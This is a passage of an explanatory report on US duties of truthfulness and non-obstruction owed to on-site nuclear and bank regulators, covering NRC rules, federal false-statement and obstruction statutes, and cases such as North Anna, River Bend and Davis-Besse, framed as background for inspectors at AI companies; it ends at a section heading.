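# Duties of truthfulness, completeness and non-obstruction owed to on-site regulators

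## On-site regulators and the duties owed to them

An on-site regulator is an official stationed at a firm, or regularly present there, to inspect or examine it. In the United States, the main examples are the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and the resident examiners at the largest banks. Much of what they learn comes from routine contact, such as walk-rounds, meetings, passing questions and requests for records. Several federal laws impose duties on staff in these exchanges, and anyone who proposes putting inspectors inside AI companies has to decide whether staff there should owe similar duties.

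During a walk-round, a resident inspector might ask an engineer whether the crew tested a valve after last week's repair. The engineer says that they tested it on Tuesday and it passed. The exchange lasts ten seconds and does not have to appear in an inspection report.

The inspector can check a good deal of this answer alone. Licensees (the companies that hold operating licences) must give Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors unfettered access to the plant. The inspector can pull the test record, read the control room log, or watch the next test, but cannot do this for every valve. Under the NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), inspectors sample at least 30 to 35 routine and post-repair tests a year at a typical site, either by watching them or by reviewing the data afterwards. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes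 the agency's standard inspections as "indicative and not diagnostic".

Some facts are also missing from the record. Suppose the crew worked the valve back and forth until it moved freely, and only then ran the official test. The valve passes and the paperwork is accurate, but it doesn't show how the valve would have behaved in an emergency. The NRC calls this unacceptable preconditioning and has inspectors look for it, but the crew members who did it are the ones who know for certain. If the engineer leaves it out, her answer is a misleading omission, because it gives the inspector a false belief even though what she says is true. Badly tightened bolts pose a similar problem, since a valve can pass its test on Wednesday and fail a year later. The procedure therefore has inspectors discuss the work with plant staff and suggests that they concentrate on practices that a test may not expose.

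### Who the on-site regulators are

The NRC started its resident inspector programme in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Resident inspectors work full time from an office at the plant, and each site has at least two, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector*. The programme had about 150 inspectors in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. The United States had 95 operating commercial reactors in March 2026 (NRC, 2026).

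Filling the posts has been a struggle, though less of one lately. Dorman (2023), in *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment for Calendar Year 2022*, reported that 14 of 54 reactor sites fell below 90% of their resident staffing in 2022. For 2025 the number was seven, as Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, noted. (The agency planned to revise the measure in between, so the two counts may not be strictly comparable.)

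Under the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), part of its inspection manual, residents' routine work includes walking through the control room and talking with operators, reading the logs several times a week, attending planning meetings and touring the plant. They may also join an operator on equipment rounds to find "undocumented plant deficiencies". If a single issue is likely to take more than about half an hour, the resident should switch to a formal inspection procedure. To keep contact with plant employees professional, the NRC discourages residents from joining them in social activities and reassigns residents after seven years at most.

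Formal inspection is shrinking. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, put the baseline programme at 2,012 inspection hours a year for a typical two-reactor site. The NRC (2026) has since approved changes that it expects to cut those hours by 38%, which would leave roughly 1,250. It kept the two resident inspectors per plant. King's reasons for keeping them were daily observation, quick response to events and early detection of problems. The time residents spend keeping up with plant status does not count towards the baseline hours. The agency also plans to inspect remotely wherever documents and staff interviews are enough, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A larger share of what the NRC knows about a plant will therefore probably come from what people there tell it.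 It is still undecided whether the next generation of reactors will have resident inspectors.

Banking has a looser version of the same arrangement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps resident examiners at the largest of them. The OCC's *Examinations* lists more than 2,000 examiners nationwide. Figures from the agency's annual report, cited by the community bank trade body ICBA (2023), imply that about 700 examiners worked on large banks that year, though not all of them were based at one.

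### Four kinds of duty

The first duty is to be complete and accurate, and in the nuclear case it falls on the firm. The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* rule, section 50.9 of its reactor regulations, requires the information that a licensee or licence applicant provides to the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records that the law requires the firm to keep, whether or not an inspector ever asks for them. A firm can breach the rule by leaving out something material, even if nobody meant to mislead. The rule also covers information that firms volunteer, such as the performance data that plants choose to send the NRC. A breach usually leads to a civil sanction, which is a notice of violation and sometimes a fine. Individual employees come under a neighbouring rule on deliberate misconduct.

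Everyone also has a second duty, not to knowingly lie or conceal. The federal false statements statute (18 U.S.C. § 1001) makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie about a material fact in a matter within federal jurisdiction, even when not under oath. The engineer at the valve and a loan officer talking to a bank examiner each owe this duty personally.

The duty not to obstruct is spread across several statutes. Besides a general crime of obstructing agency proceedings, Congress has written separate provisions for particular kinds of inspection. Section 1517 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a federal agency's examination of a financial institution. Section 1516 protects federal auditors, including people who do quality assurance inspections for the government, but it generally applies only where the firm or programme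 receives more than $100,000 a year in federal money. A 1998 statute on chemical weapons forbids anyone to impede the international inspectors who visit chemical plants, with both civil and criminal penalties.

Finally, Section 1519 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for anyone to destroy or falsify records with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the work of any federal agency. Making a false entry in a record is enough if the writer has that intent.

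These duties overlap. If a supervisor tries to satisfy the inspector by writing up a valve test that never took place, the firm has an inaccurate record and may owe a civil fine, while the supervisor faces prosecution under section 1519. If he then tells the inspector that the test went well, he has probably committed a second crime.

### What makes a fact material

The completeness rule and the false statements statute both apply only to what is material. A statement or omission is material if it has a natural tendency to influence, or is capable of influencing, the decision of the official who receives it.

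Under this test, a false statement is material if it could influence a decision, whether or not the official believed it. An engineer's assurance that a valve passed its test is therefore material even if the inspector already has the result showing that it failed. A false statement about the valve's colour is not material because it could not affect any decision, unless the plant marks its safety equipment by colour, in which case it might.

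The decision can be small. A resident inspector who hears that the valve passed will often move on, while one who hears that nobody is sure may open a formal inspection. An answer that can change that choice seems to meet the general definition of materiality, even with no licence or fine at stake. Sections 1517 and 1519 do not contain the word "material" and are limited instead by the person's purpose.

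### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers grade fault by what was going on in the person's mind. Here is the valve question again, with a worse state of mind each time:

- No fault: the engineer says the valve passed because she has read a test record that a contractor faked convincingly.
- Negligence: she answers from memory and mixes up two valves, when a glance at the log would have put her right.
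- Careless disregard: she has no idea whether the test took place and says yes to get back to work.
- Knowledge: she knows the crew skipped the test and says that it passed.
- Wilfulness: she says so knowing that the law forbids lying to an inspector.
- Corrupt purpose: her manager sends her home early so that the inspector cannot ask her about the failed test.

The list simplifies the differences between these levels. Corrupt purpose concerns why someone acts, and it can be present when nobody lies, as with the manager. The meaning of "wilful" also varies between bodies of law. NRC enforcement staff treat careless disregard as a form of wilfulness, but a prosecutor under the false statements statute must show that the speaker knew the statement was false. Deliberate ignorance falls between careless disregard and actual knowledge. If the engineer strongly suspects that the crew skipped the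 test and avoids the log for that reason, a court may treat her as if she knew.

| Duty | Source | Who owes it | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be complete and accurate | NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.9 | Nuclear licensees and licence applicants | None stated | Civil fine: $100,000 per violation per day in the Atomic Energy Act, before inflation adjustment |
| Do not knowingly lie or conceal | 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Anyone | Knowing and wilful | 5 years in prison (8 in terrorism cases) and a fine |
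| Do not obstruct a bank examination | U.S. Code, 18 U.S.C. 1517 | Anyone | Corrupt | 5 years and a fine |
| Do not obstruct a federal audit | U.S. Code, 18 U.S.C. 1516 | Anyone | Intent to deceive or defraud the United States | 5 years and a fine |
| Do not impede chemical weapons inspectors | Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 | Anyone | Wilful; knowing for the criminal penalty | Civil fine of $25,000 per violation, before inflation adjustment; 1 year in prison and a criminal fine |
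| Do not destroy or falsify records | U.S. Code, 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Anyone | Knowing, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence | 20 years and a fine |

Falsifying a record can bring a much longer prison sentence than lying aloud. An engineer who lies aloud about the valve risks five years under section 1001, but she risks twenty if she enters the same lie in the test record to mislead the NRC.

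Section 50.9 mentions no mental state, so an honest mistake can put the licensee in breach, although the degree of fault is likely to affect how severely the NRC responds. The engineer who made the mistake has committed none of the crimes in the table, because each requires at least knowledge or a forbidden purpose. Her employer bears the legal risk of her honest mistakes, so it has a reason to care how she answers questions in the corridor.

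## Completeness and accuracy in what a nuclear licensee tells the NRC

Paragraph (a) of section 50.9 contains the completeness duty, which covers required records and anything the licensee tells the NRC, from a signed application to a remark to an inspector. Paragraph (b) requires a licensee to volunteer, within two working days, any information it identifies as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for the common defence and security. A licensee breaches this duty only if it had itself identified the information as significant. It must notify the administrator of the regional office, so mentioning the problem to the resident inspector does not seem to be enough. Paragraph (b) does not apply where another rule already requires a report.

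Suppose a maintenance crew finds a crack in a pipe support. If the resident inspector asks about the support's condition and the engineer mentions the new paint but not the crack, the licensee has given incomplete information and may have breached paragraph (a). If the inspector never asks, the licensee may still breach paragraph (b), but only once it has recognised that the crack matters. If the NRC requires a record of the crew's work, leaving the crack out of that record can breach paragraph (a) even if no inspector reads it.

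### The fault under North Anna

The duty grew out of a dispute about the geology of North Anna, in rural Virginia, where the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) wanted to build four reactors. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), a local geology professor warned the company's resident engineer in 1970 that serious faulting was evident at the site. The engineer did not understand what this meant and did not tell his superiors. In April 1973, about a week after beginning its own study of the fault, VEPCO issued a safety report stating that "faulting of rock at this site is neither known nor is it suspected".

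That August a citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, took the matter to the Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator whose licensing work later passed to the NRC. The Commission decided in 1974 that the fault was inactive and let construction continue. The remaining dispute was about what VEPCO should have reported.

A licensing board within the agency found 12 false statements and fined VEPCO $5,000 for each, or $60,000 in all. No earlier fine had exceeded $5,000 in total. VEPCO argued that it had believed every statement because its engineer had never passed the warning on. The board agreed that the company had not meant to mislead anyone, but held it responsible for what its employees knew. The board conceded that a fine may not deter an innocent act, but thought it could deter ignorance by making a company work harder to gather what its employees have learned.

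After appeals within the agency, the NRC's commissioners upheld seven of the charges and set the penalty at $32,500. According to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), VEPCO's misconduct included twice failing to present evidence of suspected faulting at hearings on its construction permit and not handing over reports by its geology consultant.

In the Fourth Circuit's *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), a federal appeals court affirmed the order. By then the parties had formally agreed that VEPCO believed its statements when it made them, and nobody claimed that it had intended to deceive. The judges still accepted the agency's view that a company can make a "material false statement" without knowing that it is false. They also accepted that silence on an issue of major importance to a licensing decision can count as one. Information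 was material if a reasonable member of the agency's staff should consider it in doing their job. (The court left in place the agency's decision to clear VEPCO over a consultant's sincere and careful opinion.)

The Justice Department had recommended against prosecuting VEPCO under the false statements statute for failing to disclose the fault. The company paid a civil penalty instead, which was small for a company of its size. The Environmental Law Reporter suspected that the board had refused to suspend the construction permits because VEPCO had already invested $600 million at the site.

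### Information that the firm has recognised as significant

Under the North Anna decision, nuclear firms had a very broad duty of disclosure. The commissioners reasoned that no set of regulations could anticipate every circumstance, so an applicant had to pass on anything material to the licensing decision, even if it came from an unexpected source. In 1987 the NRC turned this case law into section 50.9 and nearly identical rules for other nuclear activities. The agency said paragraph (a) restated duties firms already had. It also stopped calling innocent errors "material false statements" and kept that label for egregious cases.

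Many commenters on the proposal wanted the NRC to drop paragraph (b). Several argued that nobody had defined "significant" and that cautious licensees would flood the agency with information. The NRC replied, in the draft notice that Chilk circulated to staff, that licensees would have to report only what they had themselves recognised as significant, and would not have to predict what the agency might consider material. Other rules already required licensees to report defects and many kinds of plant event, so paragraph (b) was meant to cover whatever those rules missed.

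Under a test based on the firm's own recognition, a firm can avoid the duty by not thinking very hard about what it has found. The NRC answered that it could infer recognition from objective signs. For example, if a manager has written a memo urging repairs before the next start-up, the firm will struggle to argue that nobody there saw the problem.

I think the North Anna facts would come out differently under paragraph (b).

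The engineer who heard the warning in 1970 did not see its significance, so VEPCO could argue that it had identified nothing to report. Its 1973 safety report would still breach paragraph (a). A firm that fails to understand a warning probably commits no breach by staying silent about it, but it risks one if it makes a statement that the warning contradicts.

The NRC dropped its proposal for a separate duty requiring licensed reactor operators to report significant information personally. One commenter predicted a "compliance nightmare" if every internal file had to be complete. The NRC replied that the standard applied only to records the NRC required firms to keep, which already had to be accurate. It added that follow-up questions from a reviewer do not necessarily mean that the information provided was incomplete.

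### When the NRC acts on a spoken mistake

Read literally, paragraph (a) makes every accidental spoken error a violation if it is material. In practice, the NRC pursues far fewer of these errors, under section 2.3.11 of its Enforcement Policy. The policy is guidance, and the commissioners can depart from it.

A revised NRC Enforcement Policy took effect on 27 February 2026. The agency's summary of the changes did not list section 2.3.11 (NRC, 2026). Chairman Wright had approved a text that tidied the section's wording but kept the previous version's tests (*Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*). The commissioners then approved the revision with edits (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The main tests date from 1987.

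People speaking aloud have no chance to reflect or to have a manager review their words, but the NRC still needs to rely on what a firm's officials tell it about significant matters. It may therefore weigh seven factors before acting on a spoken statement. For example, a resident inspector might ask an engineer in the corridor whether the crew tested a valve after its repair. She answers from memory that it passed on Tuesday, but she is thinking of the valve next to it, and nobody has tested the repaired one.

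1. *What she should have known, given her position, training and experience.* She is responsible for these valves, which counts against her. A colleague from the payroll office would get more leeway.
2. *Her opportunity to check beforehand.* She had a few seconds. She could have offered to look it up, but the question came without warning.
3. *Intent or negligence.* She was negligent, since the log would have put her right, but she had no wish to mislead.
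4. *The formality of the exchange.* It was a chat in a corridor.
5. *Whether the NRC could reasonably rely on the answer.* The inspector could reasonably use it to decide what to look at next. He would have less excuse for relying on it in a formal inspection finding, because the test record was available.
6. *The importance of the information.* This depends on the valve. If it feeds an emergency cooling system, the missing test matters a good deal.
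7. *Whether her explanation is reasonable.* Two neighbouring valves repaired in the same week are easy to confuse.

The NRC would normally take no action on this answer. Under the policy, it does not usually act on an unsworn spoken error unless the speaker showed at least careless disregard. The main exception is significant information from a "licensee official", such as facts a firm gives to obtain a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce a requirement for a time. In 1987 the NRC defined an official as a first-line supervisor or anyone more senior, or a licensed individual such as a reactor operator. The engineer in the example is neither. If a shift supervisor had given the same answer about an emergency cooling valve, the NRC could act even if the mistake was honest, and the seven factors would matter much more.

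The NRC may also take action over an unintentional error in an engineer's spoken answer if the inspector records the answer in a meeting summary and sends it to the plant, and nobody there corrects it. The engineer must have been an official or have been speaking on the firm's behalf. By then the firm has had time to check the answer, which the engineer did not have when speaking in the corridor.

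Prompt correction usually protects the firm. If the engineer checks the log after lunch and calls the inspector, the NRC will generally take no action, as long as it has not yet relied on her answer or questioned it. After that, it will normally take some action even if the firm corrects the error. The NRC is more lenient when a statement was accurate at the time but new information or an advance in technology later proves it wrong. It does not normally cite the firm in that case, provided that the firm corrected the statement when the new information arrived.

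Failing to correct an error is not normally a separate violation if the firm never identified the information as significant, but it can make the original error look worse, especially if the firm had clear opportunities to notice it. A firm that knows the information is significant and does not correct it may receive a second citation. In serious cases, where the failure casts doubt on the firm's trustworthiness, the NRC can suspend or revoke its licence.

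When the NRC does act, it grades the violation from Severity Level I, the most serious, to Level IV. The examples in the text that Wright approved turn on two things, the speaker's fault and what the NRC would probably have done with the right information:

| What the right information would probably have led the NRC to do | An official acted deliberately or with careless disregard | No such fault |
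|---|---|---|
| Order a halt to licensed activity, or take other immediate action | Level I | Level II |
| Reconsider a regulatory position, or open a substantial further inquiry | Level II | Level III |

Serious fault therefore raises the violation by one level. An honest error can still reach Level II if the truth would have led the NRC to shut down the plant. The 1987 draft listed an additional inspection as an example of a substantial further inquiry, so a wrong answer that prevents one could be a Level III violation. Level IV covers lesser failures, such as not making a required report that would have widened the next scheduled inspection.

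### The revised permit at River Bend

The NRC's *EA-98-132* (1999) is a penalty notice to Entergy, the operator of the River Bend plant in Louisiana, over what one of its managers told a senior resident inspector. On 10 October 1997, another NRC inspector had watched a technician reach across the boundary of a contaminated area wearing only cotton glove liners. The radiation work permit for the job required at least "booties and gloves". The inspector told the senior resident what he had seen before leaving the site four days later.

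On 15 October the plant's superintendent of radiation control met the senior resident at his own request. He brought access logs and four permits, and argued that the technician had broken none of them, because they let technicians decide what to wear. The relevant permit had that wording by then, but staff had added it on about 12 October, after the superintendent told them to revise all the active permits. He did not show the resident the version in force on the day of the incident, or mention that an earlier version existed.

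Entergy denied that the superintendent had done this deliberately. It argued that he was new to the job, busy with a plant outage and unaware of which permits had changed, and that he had no motive to mislead. It also argued that a different permit had applied on the day. The NRC was not persuaded, because he had discussed the new wording with his staff only days earlier and River Bend had never used it before. He had also asked for the meeting and could have postponed it if he needed more time.

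The NRC proposed a fine of $55,000. A wilful breach by a manager could have been a Level I violation, but the agency chose Level III because the glove problem had little safety significance and because of the superintendent's position in the company. It gave Entergy credit for its corrective action, which included disciplining the superintendent and training staff to communicate with the NRC, but not for finding the violation, since the NRC had found it. The superintendent received his own notice of violation.

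The NRC acknowledged that the penalty might discourage people from talking to inspectors, and that information often changes after a first discussion as more facts emerge. But the superintendent had already spoken twice to the inspector who saw the incident, and several times to his own staff. The case shows that section 50.9 applies to conversations with a resident inspector, and to true documents that leave a false impression. It is weaker evidence of how the NRC treats casual remarks, because the meeting was planned and the agency found deliberate misconduct.

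### Individuals and vendors

The superintendent's personal notice reflects a separate duty under section 50.5, the deliberate misconduct rule, which applies to individuals, including employees of licensees and their contractors. The rule has two main prohibitions, which also appear in the NRC's parallel rule for spent fuel storage. A person must not engage in deliberate misconduct that puts a licensee in violation, or would have if nobody had detected it. A person also must not deliberately submit information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in some respect material to the NRC.

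An engineer who confuses two valves has not breached the deliberate misconduct rule. An engineer who says a test took place without knowing whether it did probably hasn't either, since she does not know that her answer is false, but her employer can still be penalized for her careless disregard. A contractor who fakes a test record and gives it to the plant does breach the rule, because it also covers false information that people give to licensees. If the plant then passes the record to the NRC in good faith, the plant has also provided inaccurate information.

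The NRC can respond to an individual's misconduct with a notice of violation or an order. Knowing falsehoods can also lead to prosecution, as happened with written statements about the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The 2026 revision of the Enforcement Policy clarified the criteria for sanctions against individuals, according to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025). The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) added guidance for cases in which the person who reports a concern also committed deliberate misconduct.

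Section 50.9 binds licensees and licence applicants, but not the many other companies, such as reactor vendors, that seek NRC approval. A vendor may submit a topical report, a technical analysis that many plants can use once the NRC has approved it. An error in such a report can spread to every plant that adopts it. In 2013 James Lieberman, a nuclear safety consultant, petitioned the NRC to extend the duty to everyone who seeks its approval.

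The Federal Register's *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* (2015) sets out the NRC's response to the petition. More than once, the NRC had approved a company's quality assurance programme on paper, then found on inspection that the company was not carrying it out properly. If such a company was not a licensee or licence applicant, the NRC could not penalise it for incomplete or inaccurate information and could only take administrative action, such as issuing a notice of nonconformance. The petition drew three comments from two people, all in favour. The NRC agreed that vendors should owe the duty, closed the petition's docket and said it would consider the issue in its rulemaking process. Section 50.9 still applies only to licensees and licence applicants. The gap mainly concerns honest and careless errors, because a vendor who knowingly lies to the NRC can face prosecution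 under the false statements statute.

The NRC has repeated the completeness duty in section 53.070 of Part 53, its new licensing rules for advanced reactors. Licensees of those reactors will have to give the NRC complete and accurate information whether or not the reactors have resident inspectors.

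## Knowing falsehood and concealment under the federal false statements statute

The completeness duty binds only licensees and applicants, and they can breach it by accident. Section 1001 of Title 18, the federal false statements statute, binds everyone but punishes only people who act knowingly and wilfully. It sets out three offences: falsifying, concealing or covering up a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device"; making a materially false, fictitious or fraudulent statement; and making or using a document known to contain one. The maximum prison sentence for each offence is five years, or eight if the case involves terrorism or certain sex crimes. The fine can normally reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation.

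According to *USA v. David Geisen* (Gibbons, 2010), a federal appeals court opinion, prosecutors in a false statement case must prove that the defendant knowingly and wilfully made a statement that was false or fraudulent, was material, and concerned an activity within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The elements of a false document charge are much the same. For concealment, prosecutors must instead show that the defendant hid a material fact by a trick, scheme or device, and courts normally also require that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose that fact.

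The court in that case took "knowingly and wilfully" to mean that the speaker knew the statement was false and intended to deceive. Since 2014 the Justice Department has also accepted that the speaker must have known the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily that it violated section 1001.

### Unsworn answers and bare denials

Jurisdiction is rarely hard to prove. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court held that jurisdiction covers any matter on which an agency has authority to act, even if the agency cannot issue a binding decision. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), it held that prosecutors need not prove that the speaker actually knew a federal agency was involved. The lie does not have to go to a federal official. Appeals court judge Daughtrey described the convictions of two employees of a Kentucky water district who had sent falsified water readings to a state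 agency. States enforce federal drinking water standards, so the readings still concerned a federal matter. The statute isn't limited to particular industries, so it already covers AI companies that deal with federal agencies.

The speaker does not have to be under oath, either. O'Brien's (2014) appeal opinion concerns John Schulte, who was convicted on a charge of making five false statements in a voluntary interview with the Food and Drug Administration. A knowing lie to a resident inspector about something material can therefore be a crime, even in a corridor conversation. The statute also applies to inspectors. The American Nuclear Society's *Former NRC inspector found guilty of making false statements* reports that a former senior resident inspector pleaded guilty to making false statements in his inspection reports.

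A one-word false denial can violate section 1001. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents visited a former union officer at home and asked whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers his union represented. He said no, but the agents already had company records showing that he had taken money. Until then, many lower courts had refused to apply section 1001 to an "exculpatory no", meaning a plain denial of wrongdoing. The Supreme Court found no such exception in the text and upheld his conviction, despite objections that this was unfair to people whom investigators take by surprise.

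Brogan could have declined to answer. An engineer at a nuclear plant can also avoid violating section 1001 by declining to answer, or by truthfully saying that she doesn't know.

### Silence and half-truths

Merely failing to volunteer bad news is normally not a crime under section 1001. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a government official had asked his agency's ethics staff about a golf trip to Scotland with a lobbyist. Prosecutors charged him with concealing the lobbyist's interest in the agency's property, and argued that a person who starts talking to the government must tell it everything relevant. The federal appeals court in Washington threw out the concealment convictions because they required a specific duty to disclose specific information, such as one imposed by a statute, regulation or government form.

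The NRC's completeness rule can supply a duty to disclose, although a defendant might argue that its wording is too general. The prosecutor's task is easier when the agency has asked a direct question. If the NRC asks a plant to describe every obstacle to inspecting a pipe, the plant must answer completely, and an engineer who knowingly deletes an obstacle from the draft has hidden something the plant had to disclose. The completeness duty belongs to the company, but section 2 of Title 18 lets prosecutors charge anyone who wilfully causes another person to commit the forbidden act.

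Half-truths are harder to classify. *Thompson v. United States* (2025) concerned a Chicago politician who had taken three loans from a bank, for $110,000, $20,000 and $89,000. The bank failed, and a company collecting its debts for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation billed him for about $269,000, including interest. He disputed the bill and said he had borrowed $110,000, which was true of the first loan but left out the other two.

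Prosecutors charged him under section 1014 of Title 18, which covers false statements made to influence certain banks and financial agencies. The lower courts upheld his conviction, reasoning that a misleading statement was enough. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because section 1014 refers only to a "false" statement and some misleading statements are true. It sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether a jury could have found his words false in context. The question a speaker is answering affects what the answer conveys. "I borrowed $110,000" is more clearly false as an answer to "How much did you borrow in total?" than as a remark about one loan.

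The same reading of "false" would probably apply in section 1001. But that statute also covers "fraudulent" statements, which lawyers have long taken to include some half-truths, and it makes concealment a separate offence. If an engineer says that a valve passed its test but not that the crew worked it loose first, her answer is probably not false in the sense used in *Thompson*. A prosecutor could still call it fraudulent, or charge her with concealment and cite the completeness rule as the source of the duty to disclose. *Thompson* did not decide whether either approach would succeed.

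### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

In 2001 the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC) operated Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on the shore of Lake Erie in Ohio. The reactor's lid, or head, was a steel dome about ten feet across and more than six inches thick. Operators lowered control rods into the core through 69 tubes in the head, called nozzles. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. A stainless steel lining protected the underside of the head, but nothing protected the top if water leaked out.

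Staff could look at the top only during refuelling, once every two years, by pushing a camera on a pole through five-by-seven-inch openings. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who oversaw the 1996 inspection, estimated he had seen 50 or 60% of the surface. He suggested cutting access doors. In September 2000 managers put off a plan to do so for financial reasons, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2011).

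During the refuelling shutdown in the spring of 2000, rust-stained boric acid had flowed out of the openings like lava and blocked five of them. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system, had a crew loosen the deposits with hot water and metal bars. He also placed a hold on restarting the reactor. His superior David Geisen, the plant's design engineering manager, lifted the hold on the basis that staff would clean the head completely before restart, but they did not manage to.

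Early in 2001, operators of the similar Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. A nozzle cracked in this way could blow out of the head and let cooling water escape. The only outward sign had been a little boric acid that looked like popcorn at the base of the nozzles. The NRC had assumed that a dangerous crack would cause a large, obvious leak first.

On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent affected plants a bulletin asking them to describe their inspections of the head over the previous four years and anything that had limited their view of the bare metal. Plants at high risk, including Davis-Besse, also had to inspect by 31 December or explain why they could safely run for longer. FENOC wanted to delay the inspection until its next refuelling, in April 2002.

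### What the company told the NRC

FENOC sent its first letter on 4 September. Siemaszko's original draft said that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles in 2000. After Goyal questioned the figure, it was changed to "majority", then to 90%, and then removed. The final letter still described only "some accumulation" of boric acid and said that the narrow gap above the head did not impede inspection. Goyal refused to approve the letter until Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor coordinating the response, assured him in person that Siemaszko could see the whole head on the videos.

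The NRC was not satisfied and warned on 28 September that it might order a shutdown, after which Geisen became more involved. On 3 October he told NRC staff by telephone that the inspections had covered the whole head except for a few nozzles. For a meeting on 11 October he compiled a slide stating that video from 1998 or 2000 had verified that every nozzle was free of the popcorn deposits. He realised soon afterwards that those two inspections could not support the claim, but left the correction for later letters.

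FENOC relied on the 1996 inspection instead. Geisen had Siemaszko add it to a table giving the condition of each nozzle, although Siemaszko had not worked at the plant in 1996. The company argued that because staff had seen no leaks in 1996, a crack could have started to leak in May 1996 at the earliest. The crack would then need seven and a half years, until late 2003, to grow beyond a safe size, so the company concluded that the plant could run until April 2002. If staff had not seen most of the nozzles properly in 1996, the calculation had no reliable starting date.

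Melvin Holmberg, an NRC inspector, later went through the videos nozzle by nozzle. The table below compares what he found with what FENOC had reported, using the figures that Gibbons gave:

| Inspection | Nozzles FENOC reported viewing, out of 69 | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles visible clearly enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
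| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The last column does not directly measure how much FENOC exaggerated, because FENOC's letter of 17 October did not claim that every view met the NRC's standard. But even on a loose meaning of "viewed", the video for 2000 showed about half the number the company had reported.

On 30 October FENOC sent photographs from the inspections, with captions by Geisen. In one caption, he wrote that staff had verified that a pile of boric acid was not "active or wet", a condition that would have meant continuing corrosion, but nobody had verified this. In another, he called the pictures representative, although they showed none of the largest deposits.

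Geisen also played parts of the videos to NRC staff on 8 November. Allen Hiser, who attended, testified that Geisen held the remote control and fast-forwarded past stretches that showed heavy deposits, but Hiser did not know whether Geisen skipped them on purpose. Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 tape. According to Hiser, Geisen also told the NRC that the 2000 tape was "even worse" and that he would not bother to show it. This was a fair warning, and no account of the meeting suggests that the NRC staff insisted on seeing the tape at the time.

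Six days later Siemaszko himself went to reassure the agency. Hiser recalled him saying something to the effect that he would swear on a stack of Bibles to the quality of the 2000 inspection. The Department of Justice's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008) quotes him as saying he was "at peace in his soul" about it.

On 4 December the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002, less than seven weeks past the original deadline. It relied on the company's letters and promise to inspect every nozzle fully. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, argues that the NRC shelved a shutdown order against its own staff's judgement. The deception may therefore explain only part of the delay.

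The inspection found five cracked nozzles. On 5 March 2002, according to Nuclear Engineering International, maintenance workers also found a football-sized hole in the head. They found it by chance, when one of the cracked nozzles moved. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, about a quarter to three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold in the cooling water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC kept the plant shut until March 2004.

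### The prosecutions

In January 2006 a grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook. The first of the five counts charged concealment across the whole series of letters and meetings, and the other four each concerned a single letter. A jury tried Geisen and Cook together in October 2007, and another tried Siemaszko in August 2008.

| Count | Subject | Geisen | Siemaszko | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
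| 1 | Concealment in the letters and meetings | Guilty | Guilty | Acquitted |
| 2 | Letter of 17 October, with the nozzle table | Acquitted | Guilty | Acquitted |
| 3 | First letter of 30 October, with a risk analysis | Guilty | Not convicted | Acquitted |
| 4 | Second letter of 30 October, with the photographs | Guilty | Not convicted | Not charged |
| 5 | Letter of 1 November, with a fuller risk assessment | Acquitted | Guilty | Acquitted |

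The jurors gave no reasons, but their verdicts partly match who produced which material. Siemaszko prepared the table and Geisen wrote the captions. Siemaszko was not listed among those who reviewed the 1 November letter, but its author had relied on his table. In August 2001, Cook emailed colleagues asking them to review wording meant to make clear that staff had not been able to see all of the head, which suggests he was not trying to hide that fact.

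Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Siemaszko got three years of probation and a $4,500 fine. Neither man went to prison, but the court restricted their work in the nuclear industry during their probation.

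In January 2006 FENOC agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on charges as long as the company meets agreed terms. The penalty was $23.7 million, and the rest went to community projects. FENOC accepted that the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. The NRC had separately proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million in 2005, the largest in its history, and the company paid it.

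### Proving what Geisen and Siemaszko knew

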